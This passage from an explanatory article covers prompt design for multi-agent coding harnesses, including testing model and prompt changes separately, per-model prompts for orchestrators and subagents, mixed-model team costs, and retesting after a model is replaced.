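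Trimming a prompt for one model carries a similar risk. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortened the examples in prompts to what one model needed, then tested the shortened prompts on other models. Most still worked, but one shortened for Qwen-2.5-32B failed on all five other models. These were single-answer tasks, so the success rate may differ for an orchestrator.

A developer who changes the model and the prompt together can't tell which change mattered. Testing all four combinations separates them. Suppose the twelve-file review produces these success rates:

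| | Full prompt | Short prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 70% | 60% |
| New model | 80% | 80% |

The new model accounts for the whole rise from 70% to 80%, but a developer who compared only the old system with the new one might credit the shorter prompt. The short prompt is harmless on the new model but lowers the old model's score by ten points, which matters if the harness switches back to the old model during an outage.

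### Teams with more than one model

An orchestrator and its subagents may run on different models, so each needs a prompt suited to its own model. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, found that OpenCode chooses among nine base prompts according to the model's name. A harness could choose a prompt the same way each time it starts a subagent.

A subagent's brief is harder to control because another model writes it. Willison asked whether Fable and Opus give more detail to Haiku, Anthropic's smaller model, and Wu answered that the team had no hard data. An orchestrator with a short prompt that relies on judgment might write equally loose briefs for a subagent that needs firm rules.

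A strong orchestrator appears to help. *The Harness Effect* (2026) tested one orchestration layer on six models. Delegation scored 0.85 and 0.86 out of 1 with the two strongest, but 0.42 to 0.45 with the fast, cheap ones. A vendor wrote the paper, and six models are too few to support a general rule. In the GPT-5.6 experiment, a mid-range lead with cheap workers scored 10.3% lower than the strongest model working alone.

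A team in which 16 cheap workers explored the program and the strongest model wrote the code came within 1.4 points of a team made up entirely of the strongest model, at 70% lower cost. When cheap workers wrote the code, the team did worse than the strongest model alone. The reviewers in the twelve-file review resemble the explorers, since they gather findings for the orchestrator to check.

Suppose that review uses Opus 5 as the orchestrator and Haiku 5.5 for the reviewers. Anthropic lists early stopping in long agent prompts among Haiku 5.5's differences from its predecessor. The two prompts could divide the instructions like this:

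| Subject | Orchestrator on Opus 5 | Reviewer on Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Start three reviewers and no more. | No instruction, because the harness withholds the tool. |
| Checking | Open every cited line. Do not repeat checks of your own work. | Give a line number and a reason for every fault. |
| Stopping | End with one of the four outcomes. | Continue until all four files have a verdict or an error message. |
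| Authority | Do not edit any file. | Do not edit any file. |

The harness should insert the last row into both prompts word for word, along with any blockers in explicit fields, so that these limits don't depend on how well Opus 5 briefs Haiku. The task-specific part of the brief still depends on Opus 5. A developer could compare Opus 5's own briefs with a fixed template by keeping the reviewers' model the same and counting the faults the reviewers find with each.

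After either model is replaced, the whole team should be tested again, because the messages between agents may change too. OpenAI says messages that GPT-6 models send to other agents may contain grammar or spacing errors, and that GPT-6.2 can repeat other agents' shorthand in its final answer. If a new reviewer model started writing "f7 ok exc. key" instead of a full sentence, the orchestrator could miss the exception even though its own prompt hadn't changed.
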